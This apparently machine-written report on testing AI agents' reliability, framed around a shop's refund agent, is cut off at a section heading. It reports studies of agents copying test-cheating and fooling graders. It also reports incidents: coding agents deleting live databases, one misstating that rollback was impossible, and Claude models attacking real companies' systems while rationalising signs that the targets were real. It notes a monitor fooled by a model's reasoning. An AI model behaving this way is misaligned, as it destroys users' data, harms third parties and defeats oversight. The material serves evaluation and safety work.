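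A single sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they worked alone. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they saw an empty record and no such sentence. Seeing honest teammates fail could have a similar but weaker effect. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

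#### Detection did not stop the spread

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheating attempts. But the rejected work stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. In that case, 20% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 82% if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after hidden tests, and suggests future research on whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread. It would be sensible for the shop to keep rejected decisions in the audit trail but out of the notes that other agents read.

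Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent. Three rounds later, 30% of the agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while those with none cheated 2% of the time.

#### What this does to a calculation of joint failure

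We can use those last two figures for a rough calculation about the shop's ten agents, assuming each has a 2% chance of cheating on a given day.

1. If the agents are independent, the chance that five or more cheat on the same day is less than one in a million.
2. Now suppose they share a record. The chance that at least one agent starts cheating is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%.
3. If the other nine see its work and each copies it with a probability of 44%, the chance that at least four do so is 62%.
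4. The chance that five or more cheat on the same day is therefore about 0.18 × 0.62, or 11%.

This is only an illustration, since it ignores any further spread and takes its rates from programming tasks. Still, dropping the assumption of independence raises the estimate from one in a million to one in nine. The same problem affects tests, because ten agents that share notes do not provide ten independent trials. Testing an agent on its own can also miss behaviour that appears only when agents interact. An assessor should have the agents tested in the same arrangement the shop will use, with the shared notes switched on.

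#### Reasons for caution

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat 84 times, never copied it and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did. In most of the experiments, Vaid used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and planted the first cheat.

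The habit also did not always carry over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Starting each complaint in a new conversation might therefore be an easy way to limit the damage, if the result holds for other kinds of work.

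Cheating can spread among agents even when no one plants an example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs, one of which found a flaw in the automatic checker. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 also coordinated through an unapproved message board. But a shared channel may attract agents that were already misbehaving. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat,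 and concludes that it is still unclear how strongly misbehaviour spread between agents. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because chance, not the agents' own behaviour, determined what most of them saw.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these measurements depend on an agent behaving in a test as it does in real use. An agent that can tell the difference might follow the rules more carefully during a test, which would make its measured failure rate too low. Or it might take more risks if it concluded that nothing in the test was real.

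There is evidence that models take account of how their work will be graded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns on the dangers of AI, describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. It quotes a study in which 72% of cheating episodes came with a written justification, and cites a March 2026 Anthropic report on signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-browsing benchmark as a test. This evidence supports the concern but does not show how much recognising a test changes a customer-service agent's results.

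A tester can check directly whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a shop takes 500 closed complaints, changes the personal details and prepares two versions of each. One version has obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User and order number 12345, and the other looks like an ordinary complaint. If the agent gets 5 of the obvious tests wrong and 25 of the ordinary-looking complaints, it is probably reacting to the signs, and the shop should ignore the lower figure. If the results match, the agent may still be recognising both versions as tests from something less obvious, such as a payment service that always replies instantly.

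Test complaints are harder for an agent to spot when they are mixed in with live ones. The harness has to intercept the payment request and return a realistic confirmation, so that no money moves and the agent carries on as usual. The audit trail must mark these entries as tests, or the shop's accounts will show refunds to customers who don't exist, and the mark must be in a field that the agent cannot read.

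## Fault-injection tests of recovery

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors, delays or crashes to observe how a system responds. Testers need it to find out how an agent copes when its surroundings break, because odd wordings and hidden instructions test only how the agent handles its input.

Engineers used fault injection long before language models existed, because many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the method from early tools that imitated hardware faults in processors and memory, through tools that lost or delayed network messages, to chaos engineering. In chaos engineering, a company causes controlled faults in its live services to check that they keep working. Netflix made this approach famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down servers at random. A live experiment on the refund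 agent could move real money, so researchers who test this kind of agent mostly use simulated services.

A typical test has five steps:

1. The tester runs a task without faults to establish normal performance.
2. The tester chooses a fault, the point at which it strikes and how long it lasts.
3. The agent does the same task with the fault in place.
4. The tester confirms that the fault took effect.
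5. The tester compares the outside system with what the task should have changed.

Step 4 is usually easy with ordinary software, which tends to take the same path each time, but an agent chooses its own path and may never call the broken tool. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of its runs with fault injection switched on met no fault, in some cases because the agent answered without using a tool. A tester who counts such runs as recoveries overstates the agent's resilience.

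The order of an agent's steps also determines what it could have known when it acted. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 1,191 tests with faults such as a tool that reports a changed flight booking when nothing has changed. An agent can discover this fault by reading the booking again. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. It would therefore be wrong to report all 44 as cases of an agent ignoring evidence. The agent needed better judgement in the 17 runs and an earlier check in the 27.

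### What to measure

| Measure | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Share of runs with a fault that reach the correct final state without help |
| Time to detect | Time from the start of the fault until the system or a person notices it |
| Time to recover | Time from the start of the fault until correct service returns |
| Duplicated effects | Runs in which one task caused the same external effect more than once |
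| Orphaned effects | Runs with an effect in the outside system but no final entry for it in the agent's record |
| Unresolved outcomes | Runs that end, even after an attempt at recovery, without establishing whether the action took effect |

An agent's recovery rate depends on which failures are counted. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) divides successful recoveries by the number of failures the system detected. By this definition, an agent that detects 20 of 100 failures and recovers from 18 of them would score 90%, although it recovered from only 18% of all failures. The paper therefore also defines a silent failure rate, the share of completed outputs that contain an error the system did not detect.

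Recovery times are hard to compare because researchers start the clock at different points. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts the engineers' "mean time to recovery" to groups of agents and includes the time needed to notice that something has gone wrong. Other researchers start the clock only when the recovery procedure begins.

### Resilience loss

Engineers can combine the depth and the duration of a disruption in one figure, the resilience loss:

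L = ∫₀ᵀ [P₀ − P(t)] dt

Here P₀ is normal performance, P(t) is performance t hours after the fault begins, and T is the time when performance returns to normal. On a graph, L is the area between the normal level and the curve of actual performance.

Suppose the refund agent normally settles 95% of complaints correctly. A fault cuts this to 55%, and performance then recovers at a constant rate over six hours.

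1. Performance after t hours is 55 + (40/6)t, so the shortfall is 40 − (20/3)t percentage points.
2. The integral of the shortfall is 40t − (10/3)t².
3. At t = 6, this is 240 − 120 = 120 percentage-point-hours.

The area is a triangle, so half the base times the height, ½ × 6 × 40, also gives 120. At 100 complaints an hour, each percentage-point-hour is one complaint, so the shop loses 120 correct decisions because of the fault. If performance had stayed at 55% for two hours before anyone noticed, and then taken six hours to recover, the loss would have been 200. The fault-robustness ratio is 55/95, or 0.58, in both cases.

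Different disruptions can have the same loss. An agent that runs at 75% for six hours also loses 120 percentage-point-hours, and so does one that runs at 55% for three hours and then recovers at once. A shop with enough staff to take over 20 complaints an hour but not 40 would much prefer the shallower disruption. A tester should therefore report the lowest point and the duration along with the total. The tester also has to fix the end time, T, in advance, because there is no natural choice for an agent that never quite returns to normal.

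The result also depends on what counts as performance. If the shop counts a complaint as settled once the customer has a refund, a second refund does not lower the curve. The loss integral also excludes wrong payments that are still outstanding after the agent has returned to 95%. It should therefore be reported with counts of duplicated, orphaned and unresolved effects.

### When the payment succeeds and the reply is lost

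*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) breaks this fault into five events. In the refund case, the payment service accepts the request, begins to process it, moves the £60, and writes a confirmation, which is then lost on the way back. The harness receives only a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived or the payment service were still working on it.

| Response to the timeout | Payment went through | Request never arrived | Payment still in progress |
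|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Customer gets £120 | Customer gets £60 | Customer gets £120 |
| Assume success | £60 | Nothing, and the record is wrong | £60 |
| Stop | £60, but the case stays open | Nothing, and the case stays open | £60, but the case stays open |
| Check with the payment service, and retry if it has no payment | £60 | £60 | £120 if the check comes too early |
| Retry with the same reference number, if the payment service rejects repeats | £60 | £60 | £60 |

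Retrying and assuming success are both guesses. Stopping avoids a wrong payment but leaves an employee to find out what happened. Checking gives the right result in the first two situations, but the third is much harder.

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. If a payment service accepts each reference number only once, an agent can make a refund idempotent by sending the same number with the first request and any retry. Engineers call this number an idempotency key.

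*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) compared immediate retries with a wrapper that checks before retrying and attaches a reference number. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% when the task was to send a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% when it was to record an invoice. The test used one small model and 25 runs for each result. The prompt told the comparison agent to retry without checking, so the results measure the wrapper's improvement over a bad policy. A better model might have checked without being told.

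#### How often agents repeat an action

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, put nine recent models through 25,930 runs with six simulated services, and compared each run with a ledger of the effects that had really occurred. The six leading models repeated an action at very different rates:

| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action took effect and the reply was lost | 0.5% |
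| The action was still in progress when the request timed out | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models handle a lost reply well because they nearly always check whether the action went through before retrying it. But when the action is still in progress, the check finds nothing and they try again.

Li proves that no policy based on checking alone can avoid this without a limit on how long a request may stay in progress. Suppose an agent always completes the refund within ten minutes when the first request never arrives. To do so, it must send a second request in that time. If the first request did arrive but takes eleven minutes to process, every check in the first ten minutes gives the same result as if it had never arrived, so the agent still sends the second request and the customer receives both payments.

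Waiting before the check helps if the payment service guarantees a short limit on delays. When every delayed action took 90 seconds, a rule to wait two minutes and then check gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait worked in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. Reference numbers worked better and faster. When Li let every tool accept them, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

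Giving agents a way to look up whether an action succeeded can increase duplicates. Without a look-up, the leading models asked a person for help in 87% of runs and duplicated 13% of actions. With one, they relied on it and duplicated 28% to 31%. An assessor should therefore ask how soon a payment appears in the payment service's records, and whether the agent has this information. The harness can also cause duplicates by itself. When it automatically repeated failed requests without informing the model, the share of fully correct runs fell from 72% to 50%.

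The refund tool in Li's simulation was idempotent, so these duplicates involved other actions, such as emails, support tickets and social media posts. The shop's email tool is the closest match, unless the shop's payment service ignores reference numbers. Li also told the agents to carry out every action exactly once. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate for actions still in progress rose from 58% to 71% across the six models compared.

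### Preventing duplicates does not amount to recovery

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) examined which parts of a harness prevent duplicates and which parts let it establish what happened. Xu wrote 24 cases, collected 96 responses to them from two models, and replayed those responses through different versions of one harness while injecting ten kinds of fault. The agent could add an alert, create or update a support ticket, or move a case from one state to another. The target system kept a record of effects separate from the harness's ledger. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

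The full design checks authorisation before acting, records each action in a durable ledger before sending it, and gives it a fixed identifier that the target uses to reject repeats. After a crash, it reconciles the ledger with the target. It also seals its evidence against alteration. Xu compared it with three simpler designs and with versions that each lacked one group of functions.

| Outcome, on each platform | Full design | Comparison |
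|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised effects | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 in the design without an authorisation check |
| Repeated effects after a crash or a replayed request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler design |
| Orphaned effects | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger functions |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger functions |
| Ambiguous outcomes when the crash came after the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

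The paper's title comes from the version without reconciliation, which still had the ledger and the protection against repeats. It produced no duplicates, but after each of the 100 crashes it could not determine whether the action had taken effect. If the refund agent worked like this, the customer would receive £60 once, but the shop would not know whether she had received it. An employee would have to look up the payment before anyone could close the complaint or answer her next email.

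Xu then ran a separate set of trials with lost and delayed replies. The simpler designs repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials and the full design in none. In the simpler designs' other 34 trials, the agent was moving a case between states, and the target rejected the second request because the case had already moved. A payment service that refuses a second refund on a fully refunded order would protect the shop in the same way, even if the harness had no protection of its own.

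#### The price of the safeguards

The full design completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one: 3 versus 21 on the Windows machine, and 42 versus 319 on the Linux machine. That could be a serious problem for a large payment processor. The shop's agent makes perhaps 300 tool calls an hour, and the slower machine could handle 10,800, so speed is no reason for the shop to omit these safeguards. Once recovery began, it took a median of 1.09 seconds on Windows and 0.28 seconds on Linux.

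When faults stopped the harness from storing its evidence, the full design left 75 of 100 trials unresolved, because it will not mark an action as complete without that evidence. The harness stores the evidence after it acts, so the refund could already be in the customer's account while the ledger still listed it as in progress. The alternative is to carry on with an incomplete audit trail. Stopping seems right for a large payment or a credit decision, but for a £60 refund the shop might reasonably let the agent continue if the payment service has its own record. The shop should make that choice before a storage fault occurs, and an assessor should ask what it chose.

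#### How far Xu's results carry

Xu tested one harness, on single computers, with a target built for the study. The target honoured the identities the harness sent, but a real payment service might not. Xu replayed captured responses instead of running a model, so the trials could not show what an agent would do after a fault, such as telling a customer that her refund had failed when it had gone through.

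The trials also reuse the same 24 cases, and the 96 responses contained only 42 distinct requests, so the 7,513 trials provide far fewer than 7,513 independent pieces of evidence. Matching counts on Windows and Linux show that the software behaves consistently, but not that another harness would do as well. Xu planned the trials with lost replies after seeing the first results, and has not published the code or the full records. The version without the ledger lacked four functions, so the comparison cannot show which matters most.

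Still, the main conclusion hardly depends on the sample, because a harness that never queries the target after such a crash cannot determine what happened. The figure of 117 in 200 is much less general because it probably reflects the mix of operations, as the 66 in 100 did. An assessor should not use it to predict how often another agent will duplicate its actions.

### Tests with faulty tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran 1,280 tests on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping tasks, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now well out of date. Gupta varied the wording of the tasks and injected faults into the tools. In a comparison of fault types, agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete replies, 96.25% with a mixture of faults, and 93.75% with rate limits (errors returned when a program sends too many requests). Each figure is based on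 80 runs, so the best and worst results differ by four runs.

Gupta also compared two agent designs. The simpler one, which alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). The other, which also writes reflections on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that more reflection makes an agent more resilient.

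Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested a harness that looks for signs of failure, infers the cause, and picks a matching remedy. For example, it might retry after a timeout but fetch new information if a document is out of date. They compared five designs in a total of 9,000 runs on 100 tasks. The harness succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for starting again with a new plan. With only one recovery attempt allowed, the figures were 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2%, so the harness's advantage does not come just from trying more often.

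The 98.8% success rate includes many runs in which nothing went wrong. A fixed script that could not recover from any fault still succeeded in 70.1% of runs, so roughly that share must have been free of faults. When a tool was unavailable, the new harness succeeded 75.3% of the time. The main test also used a simulated model. In 90 runs with a real model, all three methods succeeded every time. Those runs show that the harness works with a live model, but not that it works better than simple retries.

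Some of the injected faults gave no error message; instead, a tool returned a plausible but wrong answer, such as an incorrect delivery date in the correct format. Designs without a verifier, a component that checks results before the agent uses them, passed on wrong results in 13.2% to 17.6% of completed runs. With the verifier, the rate was zero. But the tasks had clear success criteria, whereas a verifier for the shop's returns policy would have to judge cases on which experienced employees disagree.

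Iannillo and colleagues based their faults on problems reported in 1,774 public projects that connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. They classified the project discussions and injected each type of fault in the proportion they found. They then tested two open models, one with six times as many parameters as the other, in three agent frameworks over 1,350 runs. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The larger model lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one.

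Between 88% and 97% of the runs with faults still finished without a crash or a timeout, depending on the model and framework. A company that monitored only whether its agent finished would have missed most of the damage. The score is also fallible, because another language model awarded it. In one run, an agent converted units from memory without calling a tool, and the judge gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task. An agent that invented a plausible delivery date might also score well.

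### Faults in messages between agents

If a shop uses one agent to assess photos and another to issue refunds, the messages between them are another weak point. Suppose the photo agent reports that a tank is cracked and that the crack runs through an old repair. If only the first half of the report arrives, the refund agent receives a message that looks normal and pays without knowing about the repair.

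Zhou and colleagues studied message faults in more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks, three models and three ways of organising the agents. They dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages, or delivered old ones. Of the 15,882 runs in which such a fault took effect, 80.2% ended in failure. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The silent share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing.

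How the agents were organised affected recovery far more than which model they used. When evidence could reach the final agent only through a single chain or a supervisor, about 3% of runs with a fault succeeded. When the evidence also had a second, direct route, 53.0% did. On a common set of tests, switching to the two-route layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. The second route helped only if the fault occurred after the evidence had been sent along both routes.

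In a smaller study, Zhou and colleagues tried two safeguards. Resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates resolved 67.9% of 106 failures, and checking whether the evidence was complete and consistent resolved the other 32.1%. Neither safeguard resolved a failure that the other did. Even with both, the agents could not recover if a fault corrupted every route by which the evidence could arrive. For the shop, asking the photo agent to repeat its report helps when a message is lost, but if the photo file itself is damaged, somebody has to ask the customer for a new picture.

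### Why the results disagree

Agents succeeded in more than 95% of runs in some of these studies and failed in most runs in others. The results differ mainly because the studies injected different faults and judged success in different ways.

| Study | Main faults | How the researchers judged a run | Result with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Temporary errors and incomplete replies | Final state of the simulated system | 96.25% passed with mixed faults |
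| Suresh Babu and Agrawal | Errors and bad data from tools | Correct completion of the task | 98.8% succeeded, including runs without faults |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Tools that stay broken | Score from a language model | Score fell by 60% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost or damaged messages | Task success, in some tasks with supporting evidence | 80.2% failed |
| Li | Timeouts that hide the outcome | Ledger of real effects | 56% duplicated actions still in progress |
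| Xu | Crashes, replays and lost replies | Record kept by the target system | 0 to 117 of 200 repeated effects |

In Gupta's test, the software returned a temporary error without running the tool, so a timeout always meant that nothing had happened and retrying was safe. An agent that simply repeated every failed request would do well in that test but, once deployed, would pay some of the shop's customers twice. Suresh Babu and Agrawal's tools mostly looked up information or did calculations, which are also safe to repeat.

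By contrast, about 91% of the faults in Iannillo and colleagues' mix were permanent, so the tool stayed broken however often the agent tried it. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that took effect were temporary or intermittent. Their test therefore measures how an agent performs without its tools and provides very little evidence about recovery once a fault has passed. If the payment service is down all day, the best the refund agent can do is tell the customer and pass the case to an employee, and it would probably get little credit for that under a task-completion score. The researchers call their mix a stress test because developers are more likely to report persistent problems than brief ones.

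The failure rate that Zhou and colleagues report also depends on missing safeguards. In their smaller study, resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates raised success on those two faults from 0% to 100%. Some of their tasks required the final result to rest on evidence delivered by the agents, which is a strict but reasonable standard for an audit. An agent could give the right answer and still fail because part of the evidence had gone missing.

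The clearest evidence that scoring matters comes from experiments that scored the same runs for both task completion and duplicated actions. A test that checks only whether a customer received her refund would pass an agent that refunded her twice. In one of Li's experiments, four models completed the task in nearly 100% of runs with faults, but duplicated an action in 20% to 40% of them. In the invoice test by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, the agent that retried without checking succeeded in 96% of runs at the highest fault level and duplicated an effect in 76%.

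An agent's report that it completed a task cannot replace a direct check for duplicates. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported completing the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. The high success rates that Rabanser and colleagues found with faulty tools may also include runs with duplicates, because their method does not count duplicates separately.

#### A recovery test for the refund agent

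An assessor can avoid most of these problems by testing lost replies in pairs. In half of the runs, the simulated payment service moves the money before the timeout, and in the other half it does nothing. An agent that always retries fails the first half, and one that always assumes success fails the second. If the agent makes no wrong payments on 299 different complaints in each half, the usual formula supports a claim that its rate of wrong payments is below 1% in each situation. The assessor should add a third set in which the payment is still in progress, because the leading models Li tested did badly there, and should check every run against the payment service's ledger.

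A fault-injection test measures how often an agent fails once a fault has occurred, but not how often faults occur. Suppose a shop's agent pays 2,000 refunds a day, and the payment service fails to reply in time for 1 in 1,000 of them, or two a day. If the agent duplicates 0.5% of those, the shop makes one double payment every 100 days on average. If it duplicates 56%, the shop makes more than one a day. The shop needs records from real use to know which faults its agent will meet and how often.

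## What incidents and surveys of deployed agents show

Most public evidence about agents in real use comes from accounts of single incidents. The best documented include two database deletions and a group of security tests in which models entered real companies' systems. Someone directly involved published an account of each.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July 2025.

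Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the app used a single database for testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so only his instructions protected the live records.

According to Tom's Hardware, the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin pressed it. It also told him that he could not undo the damage, although The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin then recovered the data himself, whereas *Fast Company*, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. None of these accounts gives the recovery time.

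The public record is mainly Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies to him. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. But it had just been wrong about the rollback, so the cause remains uncertain. Replit's chief executive promised a postmortem, according to NDTV, and the company separated test databases from live ones.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access token (a digital key) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume holding the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion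 took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, PocketOS loaded a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying PocketOS but no longer had an account in its database.

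Railway did have a recent copy. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, had spoken to Crane. It is unclear when Cooper first knew of the deletion. Crane said that Cooper acted "the moment he found out", but Crane's original post already quotes a reply from Cooper. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the delay came from poor communication and how much from staff not knowing that the backups existed.

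The two companies also disagree about the access token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens with narrower powers, but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Both accounts include the deletion request, which is good evidence of what the agent did.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation and published its "confession", in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This is much weaker evidence than the request, though Crane treats it as the agent's testimony.

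An assessor would still want to know how PocketOS combined the bookings it had rebuilt by hand with the recovered database, since the same booking could now exist twice.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then searched its own security tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases, and the company found a fourth in August.

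In each test, Anthropic asked a Claude model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
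| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Wrote that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and entered a security company's systems | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated company's system | Stopped once it concluded that the system was real |

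Anthropic had much better records than Lemkin or Crane because it kept transcripts of every run, including the models' written reasoning, but it did not examine them closely enough to notice the incidents at the time. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed until August. The earliest of the other three dates from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, the day after it started looking. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything. Anthropic's accounts do not give the organisations' recovery times.

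#### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the real systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

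Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence about whether the systems were real. Clearer signs that they were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

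The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. When the company later ran this monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. An assessor should therefore ask for a monitor's results both with and without the agent's reasoning.

Even with complete transcripts, Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. It is also unclear whether the research model's decision to stop was typical, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

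### Why incident counts are not failure rates

These cases prove that such failures happen, but not how often. The number of incidents that becomes public is roughly the product of four quantities:

reported incidents = runs × failure rate × share noticed × share of those reported

For almost every agent, only the first of these five numbers is public. Suppose a database lists 10 incidents in one year and 30 in the next. The failure rate halved if companies used agents six times as much and nothing else changed, but it stayed the same if use was constant and journalists reported three times as large a share of the failures.

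Incident reporting is selective. Lemkin and Crane both told their stories on social media, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. The AI Incident Database then built its entries from published reports, five for Replit and three for PocketOS, according to its *Railway API* page. If the shop's refund agent overpaid 180 customers by £45 each, the case would probably never reach a database.

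Entries can also become outdated. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data. Anyone who adds up losses from such entries should check what happened afterwards.

A company that looks for incidents and publishes them will also seem worse than one that does neither. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) lists known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of 30 leading agents. One was Anthropic's Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight of the index's safety fields. Moonshot AI's agent had information in one field and no listed incidents, but the lack of listed incidents is very weak evidence that it is safer.

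#### One set of incidents, three rates

Anthropic is unusual in having published how many runs it searched, but even its figures support very different rates.

| What Anthropic counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs that entered real systems | 141,006 test runs that could have had internet access | 1 in 23,501 |
| 7 such runs, after the fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
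| Runs with a severely harmful action by Mythos 5 | Runs of a simulated version of the situation | 82% |

The second rate is low mainly because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with attacking computers. The third is high partly because Anthropic used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. None of the three is a general failure rate. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an open internet connection and a task it could not complete by permitted means, but Anthropic has not published that number.

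The number of incidents in the numerator is uncertain too. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. A wider search found all four and no others of similar severity. If every such incident had the same chance of being found, even a search that missed 53% of them would have about a 5% chance of finding all four. The wider search was probably better than that, but Anthropic knew about the four cases when it designed the search, so finding them again is weaker evidence than finding four unknown ones. The total also depends on whose tests are included. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test with deliberate internet access.

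### What changes when companies report exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred. For years, California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report both how many times a car left autonomous mode (disengagements) and the miles driven in that mode.

Comparing companies' disengagement counts requires knowing how far each company drove. Suppose company A reports 40 disengagements over 2,000,000 miles and company B reports 10 over 20,000 miles. B has fewer disengagements, but its rate is 25 times as high, at one per 2,000 miles compared with A's one per 50,000. Mileage data also make it possible to test for a trend. Pan and colleagues' analysis of Waymo's record, for example, needed the number of disengagements and the miles driven for each month.

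Disengagements per mile are an imperfect measure because an empty motorway is easier to drive than a city centre, and a cautious test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. Companies can also interpret the definition of a disengagement differently. The rates are therefore more useful for tracking one company over time than for ranking several.

AI agents have no obvious unit of activity equivalent to the mile. A run could be one short reply or, as in Anthropic's incidents, 10 to 34 hours of work. For most purposes, a better unit would be an attempted external effect of a stated kind, such as a refund or a deletion. The shop's agent pays 60,000 refunds in a 30-day month. Suppose the shop checks a random 20,000 of them against the payment service's records and finds three double payments. The best estimate for the whole month is then nine. If the shop reported the three double payments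 without saying how many refunds it had checked, readers would probably divide three by 60,000 and get a third of the estimated rate.

Outside services could supply some of these denominators, but they often can't tell which requests come from agents. Railway handled the deletion request as it would one from an ordinary automated script. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of 30 agents published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, while 6 explicitly presented themselves as ordinary web browsers. A regulator that wants exposure data from banks or hosting companies would therefore first need agents to identify themselves.

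### What developers publish about testing

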